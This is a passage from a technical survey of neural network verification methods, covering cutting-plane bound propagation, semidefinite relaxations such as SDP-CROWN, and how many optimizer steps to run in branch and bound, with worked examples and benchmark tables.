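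| Saddle Point, 1,000 steps | 382 s (7%) | 417 s (7%) | 541 s (7%) |
| Saddle Point, 4,000 steps | 435 s (7%) | 403 s (3%) | 483 s (4%) |
| Gurobi, one cut per neuron | 949 s (15%) | 762 s (6%) | 800 s (2%) |

Active Set more than halved the time on Base and Wide. When the verifier used it for every subproblem on Wide, the average number of subproblems fell from about 35,900 to 1,900, though each took roughly six times as long. On Deep, the number fell less, from about 9,300 to 2,300, and each subproblem took almost four times as long, so the time fell only slightly, from 253 to 227 seconds. Running 1,650 steps was slower than running 100 on all three networks. On Deep, Saddle Point took about twice as long as the plain triangle solver.

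The verifier chooses between the two bounds by estimating the size of the search tree. Suppose each split raises the bound by $i$ on average and the current bound is $-g$. The tree below this subproblem then has about $g/i$ levels and $2^{g/i+1}$ nodes. A method whose bound is higher by $\delta$ shrinks the tree by a factor of about $2^{\delta/i}$, and the verifier uses that method only if this factor exceeds the ratio of its running time to the other method's.

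Without constraints of this kind, β-CROWN later beat every row of the table with the same splitting rule, though on different hardware.

### Any linear constraint in the backward pass

Active Set can use only one family of constraints, each of which involves a neuron and its direct inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, extended backward propagation to arbitrary linear constraints over all layers. Their method, GCP-CROWN, accepts any cut of the form

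$$\sum_i\big(h_i^Tz_i+g_i^Ty_i+q_i^Ts_i\big)\le d,$$

where $z_i$ and $y_i$ are the inputs and outputs of the activations in hidden layer $i$, and $s_i$ holds their on/off indicators.

The indicators come from the mixed-integer form of ReLU. For an unstable neuron, the constraints are $y\ge 0$, $y\ge z$ and

$$y\le us,\qquad y\le z-l(1-s),\qquad s\in\{0,1\}.$$

With $s=1$ the constraints force $y=z$, and with $s=0$ they force $y=0$. The linear relaxation allows any $s$ between 0 and 1. If no other constraint contains $s$, eliminating it turns the two upper bounds on $y$ into the slanted edge of the triangle. Earlier bound propagation therefore omits $s$, but GCP-CROWN keeps it because many of the cuts that integer-programming solvers generate contain $s$.

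Give the cut a multiplier $\beta\ge 0$ and add $\beta$ times its left side minus its right side to the objective. Suppose the backward pass reaches an unstable neuron whose output has coefficient $a$ and whose entries in the cut are $h$, $g$ and $q$. The pass then works as follows:

1. Add $\beta g$ to $a$.
2. If the new coefficient is positive, replace $y$ by the lower line $\alpha z$, as before.
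3. If the new coefficient is $-C$ with $C>0$, apply the constraint $y\le z-l(1-s)$ with weight $\pi$ and $y\le us$ with weight $C-\pi$. This gives
$$-Cy\ge-\pi z+l\pi-\big(u(C-\pi)+l\pi\big)s .$$
4. Add $\beta h$ to the coefficient of $z$ and $\beta q$ to the coefficient of $s$.

The constant $-\beta d$ goes into the bound once. In step 3, the weight that makes $s$ disappear is

$$\pi=\frac{uC-\beta q}{u-l},$$

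cut off at 0 and $C$. If it is cut off, or if step 2 applied, $s$ may keep a nonzero coefficient, and the pass adds the smaller of 0 and that coefficient to the bound. (The original paper prints $+\beta q$ in the formula for $\pi$, which contradicts its own Lagrangian.) Without a cut, $\pi/C$ is $u/(u-l)$, the slope of the triangle's upper edge. A cut that contains $s$ therefore lets the pass use a different upper slope, anywhere from 0 to 1.

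The running example on $[-2,1]$ shows the effect. Whenever neuron 2 is off, $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1)\ge 0$, so the property $f(x)>-0.6$ can fail only where neuron 2 is on. A search for violations may therefore add the constraint $s_2\ge 1$, or $-s_2\le -1$. Here $C=1$, $u=2$ and $l=-1$, which gives $\pi=(2+\beta)/3$ and

$$f(x)\ge\alpha(2x+1)-\pi(x+1)-\pi+\beta .$$

With $\alpha=\pi/2$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is $-1+\beta/2$. It rises from the LP bound of $-1$ at $\beta=0$ to $-1/2$ at $\beta=1$, which proves the property without a split.

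Any $\alpha$ in $[0,1]$ and any $\beta\ge 0$ give a valid bound, and the verifier optimizes both by gradient ascent. The best bound found this way may still be looser than the bound from the linear program with the same cuts, because the formula for $\pi$ maximizes the neuron's own term without accounting for the effect on earlier layers. β-CROWN is the special case in which every cut is a split constraint on one $z$.

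### Cuts from an integer-programming solver

Zhang and colleagues took their cuts from CPLEX, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs. They chose it after observing that such solvers sometimes proved a property with almost no branching, while fast verifiers ran out of time on it. CPLEX runs on the CPU with branching switched off, so it only generates cuts, while the GPU runs branch and bound. The verifier fetches new cuts as they appear. The cuts apply to the original problem, so they are valid in every branch. Because the cuts improve over time, the verifier works on the easiest subproblems first and leaves the hard ones until stronger cuts are available.

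The Base, Wide and Deep properties, known as the oval20 benchmark, gave these mean times:

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |
| Mixed-integer solver with α-CROWN's pre-activation bounds | 336 s (3%) | 204 s (0%) | 77 s (0%) |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s (0%) | 3.0 s (0%) | 3.9 s (0%) |

GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve all 300 properties. On the Base network, it needed about 2,600 subproblems per property, compared with β-CROWN's 208,000. Most of the difference in mean time comes from β-CROWN's three timeouts.

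The harder oval21 set has 30 properties, and an attack refutes three of them. GCP-CROWN verified 23 of the other 27 within the limit of 720 seconds per property. The best tools in the 2021 competition verified 11, and the mixed-integer solver with α-CROWN's bounds verified 15. On residual networks for CIFAR-10, with a 300-second limit, GCP-CROWN verified 63 of 72 properties, and the competition version of α,β-CROWN verified 58.

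Zhang and colleagues then examined the cuts for the 39 subproperties of oval21 that α-CROWN could not prove alone. On average, 1,683 cuts per subproperty raised the bound by 0.51 from $-2.54$, which proved four of the 39 without branching. Most of GCP-CROWN's success therefore came from combining cuts with branching. Every one of the 65,647 cuts contained at least one indicator $s$, and all but 346 involved several layers.

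### Relations within one layer

MN-BaB, a verifier from 2022, uses a narrower kind of constraint in branch and bound, which links the inputs and outputs of a few neurons in the same layer and contains no indicators. The cut in the two-neuron example has this form, since substituting $x_1=(z_1+z_2)/2$ gives $y_1+y_2\le(z_1+z_2)/2+1$.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, these constraints helped less than the solver's cuts. MN-BaB verified 10 properties on oval21. In another test, it could handle four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, and it verified no more images than β-CROWN on any of the four, even with a limit of 600 seconds per image. In the 2022 competition, it verified 19 of a new sample of 30 oval properties and came second to α,β-CROWN, which verified 25.

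A 2022 version of Lagrangian decomposition instead changes the set over which the inner problem minimizes. In the original decomposition, a layer's pre-activations can take any value in the box between $l$ and $u$. The new version replaces the box with a zonotope, the image of a box under an affine map, which can keep linear relations between neurons. In the two-neuron example, the zonotope is the diamond $|z_1|+|z_2|\le 2$, which excludes the box's corner $(2,2)$. With all multipliers at zero, the minimum of $-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ is $-4$ over the box and $-2$ over the diamond, which is the true minimum.

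The inner problem then no longer separates into one problem per neuron. Minimizing over the ReLU outputs of a zonotope amounts to exactly verifying a network with one hidden layer, which Sälzer and Lange proved is hard. A verifier can instead use a lower bound on the inner minimum, and the result is still valid.

### Cuts from branches already proved

An integer-programming solver may not return any cuts for a large network before the time limit. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, obtain cuts from the search itself. Their method, BICCOS, uses the fact that a proved subproblem contains no violation of the property. Suppose the splits that define it set the neurons in $P$ to on and those in $N$ to off. Inside this branch, the sum of the indicators over $P$ minus the sum over $N$ equals $|P|$, and for any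 other on/off pattern it is at least 1 lower. All remaining candidates for a violation therefore satisfy

$$\sum_{i\in P}s_i-\sum_{i\in N}s_i\le|P|-1 .$$

Unlike an ordinary cutting plane, this inequality can exclude true network executions, but only those for which the verifier has already proved the property. The bound with the cut applies to the remaining inputs. In the running example, $s_2\ge 1$ is such a cut and comes from the branch in which neuron 2 is off.

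Cuts taken directly from the search don't help in their own search tree. Suppose the verifier splits neuron 1 of the running example first and keeps neuron 2's range at $[-1,2]$. The best bound is $-1$ in both branches, so the verifier splits neuron 2 next. The case with both neurons off has $f(x)=0$ and gives the cut $s_1+s_2\ge 1$. But everywhere else in the tree, one of the two neurons is already on, so the cut holds automatically.

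BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut. It ranks the splits of a proved subproblem by how much each raised the bound, and always keeps those with a positive split multiplier. It drops some of the lowest-ranked remaining splits, recomputes the bound, and repeats as long as the proof still succeeds. In the example, the split on neuron 1 is unnecessary because $f(x)\ge 0$ whenever neuron 2 is off. The shorter cut $s_2\ge 1$ also applies in the branch where neuron 1 is on, and raises the bound there from $-1$ to $-1/2$ without another split.

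Two changes to the search produce more short cuts. The verifier explores the tree level by level, since proofs near the root involve few splits. It can also grow several small trees with different first splits before the main search, because a cut from one tree can help in another. Zhou and colleagues also had to extend GCP-CROWN's backward pass to handle indicators that a split has fixed at 0 or 1, so that all subproblems can share one set of cuts.

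The table shows how many properties each method verified. The cifar100 and tinyimagenet networks have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters. The last column subtracts properties that an attack refutes.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN, solver's cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| cifar100 and tinyimagenet, 2022 | 69 | 69 | 72 | 94 |
| cifar100, 2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
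| tinyimagenet, 2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

On the large networks, β-CROWN verified no more properties with the solver's cuts, but it verified three to six more per set with BICCOS. Later tests of Clip-and-Verify found smaller gains from BICCOS on the 2024 sets.

BICCOS does not replace the solver on small networks. Its oval22 result also uses the solver's cuts, and with its own cuts alone it verified 22 properties. On a wider CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, β-CROWN verified 47.5% of the images, GCP-CROWN 49.0%, and BICCOS with only its own cuts 52.0%. The automatic configuration, which can add the solver's cuts and the extra trees, verified 54.5%, and the upper limit was 65.0%. Zhou and colleagues credit the extra trees with a significant improvement, but their comparison gives little support for this. Adding the trees to the basic version raised the verified share on two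 of ten benchmarks, by half a percentage point each, and lowered it on four.

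## 2020–2026: dual bounds from semidefinite relaxations

Cutting planes tighten the triangle relaxation with extra linear inequalities, while a semidefinite relaxation tightens it by including products of different neurons' values, which capture how those values vary together. The bound still comes from multipliers and weak duality, but computing it now involves the eigenvalues of a large matrix.

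### Products between neurons

The equation $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ holds exactly when $y\ge 0$, $y\ge z$ and $y(y-z)=0$. The relaxation makes the last condition linear by collecting the number 1, the inputs and all the activations in one vector $v$ and treating every product $v_iv_j$ as a separate variable, an entry of a matrix $P$. In a real execution $P=vv^T$, but the relaxation requires only that $P$ be positive semidefinite, which means $t^TPt\ge 0$ for every vector $t$. The entries of every such matrix are the average products of the entries of some random vector, so the relaxed problem allows random activations that satisfy the network's equations only on average.

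Take a single neuron and write $r=2y-z$, which equals $|z|$ for a real ReLU. Then $y(y-z)=(r^2-z^2)/4$, so $r^2$ and $z^2$ have the same average. The average of $r$ is at most the square root of the average of $r^2$, and therefore

$$\mathbb E[y]\le\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb E[z]+\sqrt{\mathbb E[z^2]}\Big).$$

The two-neuron example from the section on cutting planes minimizes $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ for inputs in $[-1,1]$. Its LP bound is $-3$ and its true minimum is $-2$. Since $z_1^2+z_2^2=2x_1^2+2x_2^2\le 4$, the two square roots sum to at most $2\sqrt2$. The semidefinite bound is $-(1+\sqrt2)\approx-2.41$, which closes more than half of the gap without any cuts.

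For a single neuron, the semidefinite relaxation can be looser than the triangle relaxation. In the running example on $[-2,1]$, it allows neuron 2 an output of 1.04 at $x=-1/2$, where the triangle allows at most 1, and the bound is $-1.04$ instead of $-1$. Verifiers therefore usually add the upper edge of the triangle as an extra constraint.

The matrix $P$ has a row and a column for every neuron, so a network with 65,000 neurons gives it more than four billion entries. The running time of standard solvers grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

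### First-order methods for the dual

In *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization* (2020), Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues attached multipliers to the quadratic constraints, as some of the same researchers had done for the equations $y=h(z)$ in 2018. The penalized objective is a quadratic function of all the activations, and it is convex only if its matrix of second derivatives is positive semidefinite. The method ensures this with a simpler sufficient condition called diagonal dominance, which requires each diagonal entry to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A formula computes large enough diagonal entries from the other multipliers, so a projected subgradient method can run on a GPU without computing eigenvalues.

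The simpler condition excludes many good multipliers. On an MNIST network trained on attacked images, at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the method certified an error of at most 67%. The linear program certified at most 78%, and a standard semidefinite solver, run on a sample of 1,000 images, certified at most 20%. The method took about 130 seconds per image, and the standard solver took about 8,100. The method also ran on CIFAR-10 networks with 47,000 hidden units, taking roughly 1,000 seconds per image, and lowered the certified error of one network from 71.3% to 65.4%.

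The same paper proves that the full relaxation is exact when, roughly, the worst input lies far enough from every point where a neuron switches on or off, and the output's gradient there is large enough relative to the perturbation size.

An eigenvalue term makes it unnecessary to restrict the multipliers. Rescale the variables so that each lies in $[-1,1]$, and count the constant 1 as one of them, so that the penalized objective is $v^TMv$ for a symmetric matrix $M$ that depends on the multipliers. Let $N$ be the number of entries of $v$ and choose any numbers $\kappa_i\ge 0$. Since $v_i^2\le 1$ and $\|v\|^2\le N$,

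$$v^TMv\;\ge\;-\sum_i\kappa_i+N\min\big(0,\;\mu_{\min}(M+\mathrm{diag}(\kappa))\big),$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. The right side is a valid bound for every choice of multipliers and $\kappa$, so an optimizer can stop at any point. For the objective $x_1x_2$ on $[-1,1]^2$, $v$ has three entries and the smallest eigenvalue of $M$ is $-1/2$, so $\kappa=0$ gives a bound of $-3/2$. Setting $\kappa_i=1/2$ for the two inputs raises the smallest eigenvalue to 0, and the bound becomes the true minimum of $-1$.

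Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, used iterative eigenvector methods, which need only matrix-vector products. Forward and backward passes through the network compute these products, so the solver never stores the matrix. Its memory use grows linearly with the number of activations, and each iteration takes a fixed number of passes. However, an iterative method approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, so its estimate can make the bound too high. A final certificate therefore needs a guaranteed lower bound on the eigenvalue.

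The experiments used two networks that had not been trained to make verification easy. The share of images verified against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, which change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, rose from 1% to 88% on MNIST and from 6% to 40% on CIFAR-10. Dathathri and colleagues also verified a quadratic stability property of a decoder, a network that generates data from a short code.

### Why intervals are loose for $\ell_2$ perturbations

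An $\ell_2$ bound limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so the input region is a ball. The smallest box that contains an $n$-dimensional ball of radius $R$ has corners at distance $\sqrt n\,R$ from the centre. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, that is 28 times the radius.

Backward linear bound propagation handles the input ball itself exactly, because the minimum of a linear function over a ball has a closed form. The looseness comes from the activations. Their bounding lines have to hold for every combination of pre-activations between $l$ and $u$, including corners of the box that no input can reach. Take $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ on the disc of radius 1. Both neurons range over $[-1,1]$, so the upper lines give

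$$-\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)-1\ge-\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2}-1\approx-1.71 .$$

The true minimum is $-\sqrt2\approx-1.41$.

### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the backward pass but changes the constant term that each layer contributes. Suppose the pass has reached the expression $\sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)$, and the layer's pre-activations $z$ lie in a ball of radius $R$ around $\hat z$. The pass then needs a linear function $g^Tz+h$ that is a lower bound on this expression over the ball.

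The paper derives $h$ from a semidefinite relaxation, but for given slopes $g$ weak duality also leads to it directly. Move the ball constraint into the objective with a multiplier $\lambda>0$:

$$\min_z\;\sum_i\big(a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_i)-g_iz_i\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|z-\hat z\|^2-R^2\big).$$

The problem now separates by neuron. For $z_i\ge 0$ the terms in $z_i$ are $(a_i-g_i-\lambda\hat z_i)z_i+\lambda z_i^2/2$, and for $z_i=-t\le 0$ they are $(g_i+\lambda\hat z_i)t+\lambda t^2/2$. With

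$$\phi_i=\min\{a_i-g_i-\lambda\hat z_i,\;g_i+\lambda\hat z_i,\;0\},$$

each neuron's minimum is $-\phi_i^2/(2\lambda)$, and the constant is

$$h(g,\lambda)=-\frac12\Big(\lambda\big(R^2-\|\hat z\|^2\big)+\frac{\|\phi\|^2}{\lambda}\Big).$$

SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN, so $g_i$ is $a_i$ times the slope of the neuron's lower or upper line. It replaces α-CROWN's constant with $h(g,\lambda)$ and continues to the layer below. It adds only one parameter per layer, $\lambda$. In the experiments, Adam adjusted $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ together for 300 steps.

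The method also needs a ball containing the values of each hidden layer. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, and a weight matrix multiplies it by at most its spectral norm. The ball can therefore be centered at the layer's value for the unperturbed input, with a radius equal to the input radius times the spectral norms of the weight matrices up to that layer. An extension in the paper's appendix replaces the ball with an axis-aligned ellipsoid and combines it with the interval bounds.

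If the ball is centred at zero, the best $\lambda$ gives $h=-R\|\phi\|_2$, which Chiu and colleagues prove is the best possible constant for any given slopes. α-CROWN's constant is $-R\|\phi\|_1$, which can be up to $\sqrt n$ times as large in magnitude. In the disc example, the constant improves from $-1$ to $-\sqrt2/2$ and the bound reaches the true minimum. The factor $\sqrt n$ applies to the constant of a single ReLU layer, so the final bound can improve by less. There is no such optimality theorem for balls centred elsewhere.

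The worked example in SDP-CROWN, a network that computes $-|x_1-x_2|$ on a disc, overstates the gain. SDP-CROWN raises the lower bound from $-2$ to the true minimum of $-\sqrt2$, but ordinary bound propagation also gives $-\sqrt2$ if it computes its pre-activation bounds with a backward pass instead of interval arithmetic.

The experiments used 200 images per network. The largest network has 2.47 million parameters and 65,546 neurons, including the 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs. The table gives the share of images verified and the average time per image. The Lipschitz column gives results for bounding the change in output using only the product of the spectral norms, and its time is the total for computing that product.

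| Network and radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Lipschitz | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% (0.02 s) | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 54% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 0% (66 s) | 0% (307 s) | 77% (1 s) | 79.5% (88 s) | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, 24/255 | 0% (8.7 s) | 3% (193 s) | 33% (0.3 s) | 49.5% (16 s) | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 2.5% (47 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) | 63.5% (73 s) | 72.5% |

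Chiu and colleagues had retrained all the networks to have small spectral norms, which suits a method that propagates balls. On the large MNIST network, the Lipschitz bound alone verified 77% of the images. A full semidefinite solver finished only on the fully connected network. It verified 53% of the images there, so SDP-CROWN loses much of the tightness of the full relaxation, but the solver took 0.3 hours per image.

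### Geometric and functional loss

Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, examine why SDP-CROWN weakens on networks trained without such limits. They separate two causes of looseness:

- *Geometric loss* arises because the bounding functions must hold on a simple set, such as a box, that is larger than the set of pre-activations the network can produce.
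- *Functional loss* arises because the verifier searches only some of the linear functions that are valid on that set.

α-CROWN has no functional loss within a layer, since for some $\alpha$ its linear function has the same minimum over the box as the ReLU expression. Its box can cause a large geometric loss. SDP-CROWN reduces the geometric loss, but its ellipsoid has to be parallel to the coordinate axes, and a weight matrix generally rotates the true set. For example, the map from $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(x_1+x_2/10,\;x_1-x_2/10)$ turns the unit disc into a thin diagonal ellipse. SDP-CROWN encloses the ellipse in a disc that is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. It also has functional loss when the ellipsoid is not centred at zero, because α-CROWN chose the slopes for the box.

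### Affine-image SDP-CROWN

The new method keeps the pre-activations in the form $z=Wx+b$, with $x$ in an ellipsoid that contains the previous layer's outputs. For an $\ell_2$ ball at the input, this describes the first layer's pre-activations exactly. In later layers, the only geometric loss comes from the previous layer's ellipsoid. The verifier also optimizes the slopes $g$ freely, which reduces the functional loss.

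The difficulty is a matrix condition. Each neuron now has its own multiplier $\lambda_j\ge 0$ for the constraint $r_j^2\le z_j^2$, where $r_j$ again stands for $|z_j|$. The resulting term $-\frac12\sum_j\lambda_jz_j^2$ curves downwards, so its minimum over the ellipsoid depends on the largest eigenvalue of

$$M=DW^T\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)WD,$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The bound pays $\omega/2$ for some $\omega$ at least as large as this eigenvalue. Requiring exactly that is a dense semidefinite constraint, too expensive to enforce at every step. SDP-CROWN's substitute is $\omega\ge\|WD\|_2^2\max_j\lambda_j$, which uses only the largest factor by which $WD$ stretches any vector.

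Chiu and colleagues replace the constraint with scaled diagonal dominance. For any positive numbers $t_i$, the largest eigenvalue of $M$ is at most

$$\max_i\Big(M_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{t_j}{t_i}|M_{ij}|\Big),$$

so $\omega$ can take this value. Poor scalings $t_i$ loosen the bound but never invalidate it, and gradient ascent adjusts them along with the multipliers. To see what the scaling does, take the matrix with rows $(4,1)$ and $(1,1/4)$, whose largest eigenvalue is $4.25$. With $t=(1,1)$ the formula gives 5, and with $t=(4,1)$ it gives exactly $4.25$. The 2020 method of Dvijotham and colleagues had used the same kind of rescaling, but inside a solver for the whole network instead of a backward pass.

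For a convolutional layer, an entry of $M$ can be nonzero only if some convolution window contains both of the corresponding inputs, so most entries are zero and a GPU can skip them. During branch and bound, the verifier adds β-CROWN's split multipliers and keeps the affine-image multipliers at their values from before the first split, so it has to compute the most computationally demanding term only once.

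The main test used five networks trained without limits on their spectral norms. In the table, "normal" and "attacked" describe the images each network was trained on. The two CIFAR-10 networks trained on attacked images are CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Adv4. The branching verifiers had a limit of 150 seconds per image.

| Network and radius | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with branching | Upper limit |
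|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal, 0.15 | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 69% (10.1 s) | 86.5% (26.7 s) | 98% |
| MNIST, attacked, 0.25 | 3.5% (147 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 96.5% (7.0 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal, 8/255 | 25% (104 s) | 34.5% (7.4 s) | 51.5% (21.1 s) | 61.5% (40.3 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Adv, 32/255 | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 39.5% (24.6 s) | 49% (49.1 s) | 63.5% |
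| CIFAR-10, Adv4, 32/255 | 13.5% (116 s) | 14.5% (7.3 s) | 37.5% (20.9 s) | 42% (43.0 s) | 53% |

The paper reports improvements of "17% to 57.5%", and of 27% to 63.5% with branching, in percentage points over the best earlier verifier on each network. On the attacked MNIST network, for instance, the share of images verified rose from 33% to 90.5%.

Without branching, the gain over SDP-CROWN was only 2 to 11.5 points on the nine networks with small spectral norms from the 2025 experiments, because the ball is already nearly tight for these networks. The large CIFAR-10 network went from 63.5% to 66.5%, and to 70.5% with branching, in 14.3 seconds per image.

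On the networks without limits, freeing the slopes tightened SDP-CROWN's average bound, adding the affine image tightened it further, and optimizing the scaling gave the tightest average bound.

The five networks in the table are small, with about 4,800 to 6,200 hidden neurons each, and the method imposed the affine-image constraint only on their first layer. So the results do not show how much the constraint helps in deeper layers or in large networks trained without limits. The theory covers other perturbation norms, including $\ell_\infty$, but the experiments tested only $\ell_2$. The method supports only ReLU networks.

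## 2021–2026: how many iterations are worth running

Every step of the optimizer gives a valid bound, so a verifier can stop at any point. More steps usually tighten the bound but take longer. In branch and bound, this choice arises in every subproblem, and the best number of steps depends on how quickly splitting would tighten the bound by the same amount.

### The time for one step

Let $P_{\mathrm{out}}$ be the time for the backward pass that bounds the output, and $P_i$ the time for the pass that bounds all the neurons in hidden layer $i$. Suppose that computing the gradient takes $\gamma$ times as long as the passes themselves. If the optimizer adjusts the pre-activation bounds along with the output bound, $K$ steps on one problem take

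$$t(K)=K\,(1+\gamma)\Big(P_{\mathrm{out}}+\sum_i P_i\Big).$$

If the pre-activation bounds stay fixed, the sum over layers drops out.

Recomputing the pre-activation bounds is usually the largest part of the work in a step. Consider a network with 100 inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output. The backward pass for the output multiplies a single row of coefficients by four weight matrices in turn, which takes 40,000 multiplications. The passes for hidden layers 2, 3 and 4 each start with 100 rows and go through one, two and three matrices, which takes 6 million multiplications in total. A step that recomputes the bounds therefore needs about 150 times as many multiplications as one that doesn't. The running time grows by less on a graphics processor, which handles many rows at once.

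Luna, the C++ program for α-CROWN, avoids part of this work by running interval arithmetic first and starting backward passes only for neurons that remain unstable. The first hidden layer needs no pass because interval arithmetic is exact there. If interval arithmetic proves half the neurons in the later layers stable, the 6 million multiplications fall to 3 million. But Luna optimizes lower and upper bounds in two separate runs, which doubles the number of steps. LeCates and Wu accept this because the best slopes for the two bounds usually differ. A verifier that only has to prove $f(x)>c$ needs just the lower bound and can skip the upper-bound run.

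### When extra steps save time in branch and bound

If the search needs $N(K)$ subproblems with $K$ steps each, and each subproblem takes time $t(K)$, the total time is about $N(K)\,t(K)$. An extra step saves time only if it reduces the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increases the time per subproblem.

In the running example on $[-1,1]$, proving $f(x)>-0.6$ by input splitting with CROWN's fixed slope takes five passes: one on the whole interval, one on each half, and one on each half of $[-1,0]$. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.25 proves it without splitting, in three passes and two gradients. If a gradient takes as long as a pass, the two methods take the same time. On a graphics processor, splitting would be faster, because its five passes form three batches, while gradient ascent has to run its five computations one after another.

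In larger problems, the balance depends on how much each split raises the bound. Suppose the bound starts 1 below the threshold, optimization can close at most half of that gap, and every five steps halve the distance to this limit. Suppose also that one step takes as long as the rest of the verifier's work on a subproblem. If each split raises the bound by $i$ and the gap to the threshold after optimization is $g$, the tree has about $2^{g/i+1}$ subproblems, an estimate that De Palma and colleagues used to choose between relaxations. The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time, in units of one pass.

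| Steps per subproblem | Gap left | Splits gain 0.05: subproblems | Time | Splits gain 0.25: subproblems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2,097,152 | 2,097,152 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 65,536 | 393,216 | 16 | 96 |
| 10 | 0.625 | 11,585 | 127,000 | 11 | 124 |
| 20 | 0.531 | 3,158 | 66,000 | 9 | 183 |
| 40 | 0.502 | 2,104 | 86,000 | 8 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 2,048 | 207,000 | 8 | 808 |

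When splits achieve little, the search is about 30 times as fast with 20 steps as with none, and it takes three times as long with 100 steps as with 20. When splits achieve a lot, any optimization wastes time. Real measurements with Active Set show a similar pattern. Of its three iteration budgets, the middle one was fastest on the Base network and the smallest was fastest on Wide.

### Budgets in published experiments

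| Experiment | Parameters | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, original problem | slopes | 100 |
| Xu and colleagues, each branch | slopes | up to 10 |
| Wang and colleagues | slopes and split multipliers | 20 |
| LeCates and Wu | slopes | 20 for each of the two bounds |
| Kern and colleagues | slopes | 20 for each of the two bounds |
| SDP-CROWN | slopes and one multiplier per layer | 300 |
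| Active Set | multipliers of the triangle and of extra constraints | 100 to 1,650 |

Xu and colleagues can run ten times as many steps on the original problem as on a branch because they optimize the original problem only once. The highest iteration counts in the table are for relaxations tighter than the triangle, which leave more room to improve the bound.

The step size matters as much as the number of steps. LeCates and Wu start both Luna and auto_LiRPA with a step size of 0.5 and shrink it after every iteration of Luna's loop, which helps avoid cycles like the one in the running example.

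### Optimizing without repeating the pass

A verifier can also make each step much shorter by optimizing only what comes after the backward pass. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, do this in a solver for general minimization problems, which have a nonlinear objective, nonlinear constraints and a finite range for every variable. One batch of backward passes gives a linear lower bound $a_0^Tx+c_0$ on the objective and a linear lower bound on every constraint function. Write the latter together as $Ax+c$. Every feasible point in the box $B$ satisfies $Ax+c\le 0$, so for any $\lambda\ge 0$

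$$d(\lambda)=\min_{x\in B}\big(a_0^Tx+c_0+\lambda^T(Ax+c)\big)$$

is a lower bound on the objective. It has the same form as β-CROWN's bound with split constraints. For example, to minimize $x$ on $[0,1]$ subject to $x\ge 1/2$, the formula gives

$$d(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda}{2}+\min(0,\,1-\lambda).$$

At $\lambda=0$ the bound is 0, because it ignores the constraint, and at $\lambda=1$ it is the true minimum of $1/2$.

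The coefficients of the dual function $d$ stay fixed as $\lambda$ changes, and evaluating $d$ takes a number of operations proportional to the number of constraints times the number of variables. Twenty steps on $\lambda$ therefore need one round of backward passes and twenty short evaluations, whereas twenty α-CROWN steps need twenty rounds of backward passes and their gradients. But even the best $\lambda$ gives only the optimum of a linear program built from one fixed set of relaxation lines, so more steps on $\lambda$ cannot compensate for loose lines.

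GEAR runs a fixed number of Adam steps on $\lambda$ in each box and keeps the best bound. These steps can end far from the linear program's optimum, so GEAR also tries multipliers from PDHG, the general first-order method behind PDLP, and keeps the better of the two bounds. It uses gradient steps for clipping too, because Clip-and-Verify's method of adjusting one multiplier at a time becomes slow when there are many constraints.

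GEAR tightens the lines themselves with formulas instead of an optimizer. A product $xy$ over a rectangle has two standard planes below it, and GEAR takes the one with the higher minimum. For $x$ in $[-5,-1]$ and $y$ in $[-5,-2]$, the planes' minimums are $-10$ and 2, and 2 is also the true minimum of the product. The choice takes two evaluations. The chosen plane is best only for that product on its own, so this rule can have the same weakness as CROWN's area rule for ReLU.

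### Training without the inner loop

During training, the network changes after every update, so slopes optimized for one version are soon out of date. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses plain CROWN during training. Its networks predict low-cost operating points for an electricity grid, and the points must respect limits on voltage, current and generator output. CROWN gives an upper bound on the worst violation over all permitted loads, and the training loss penalizes that bound.

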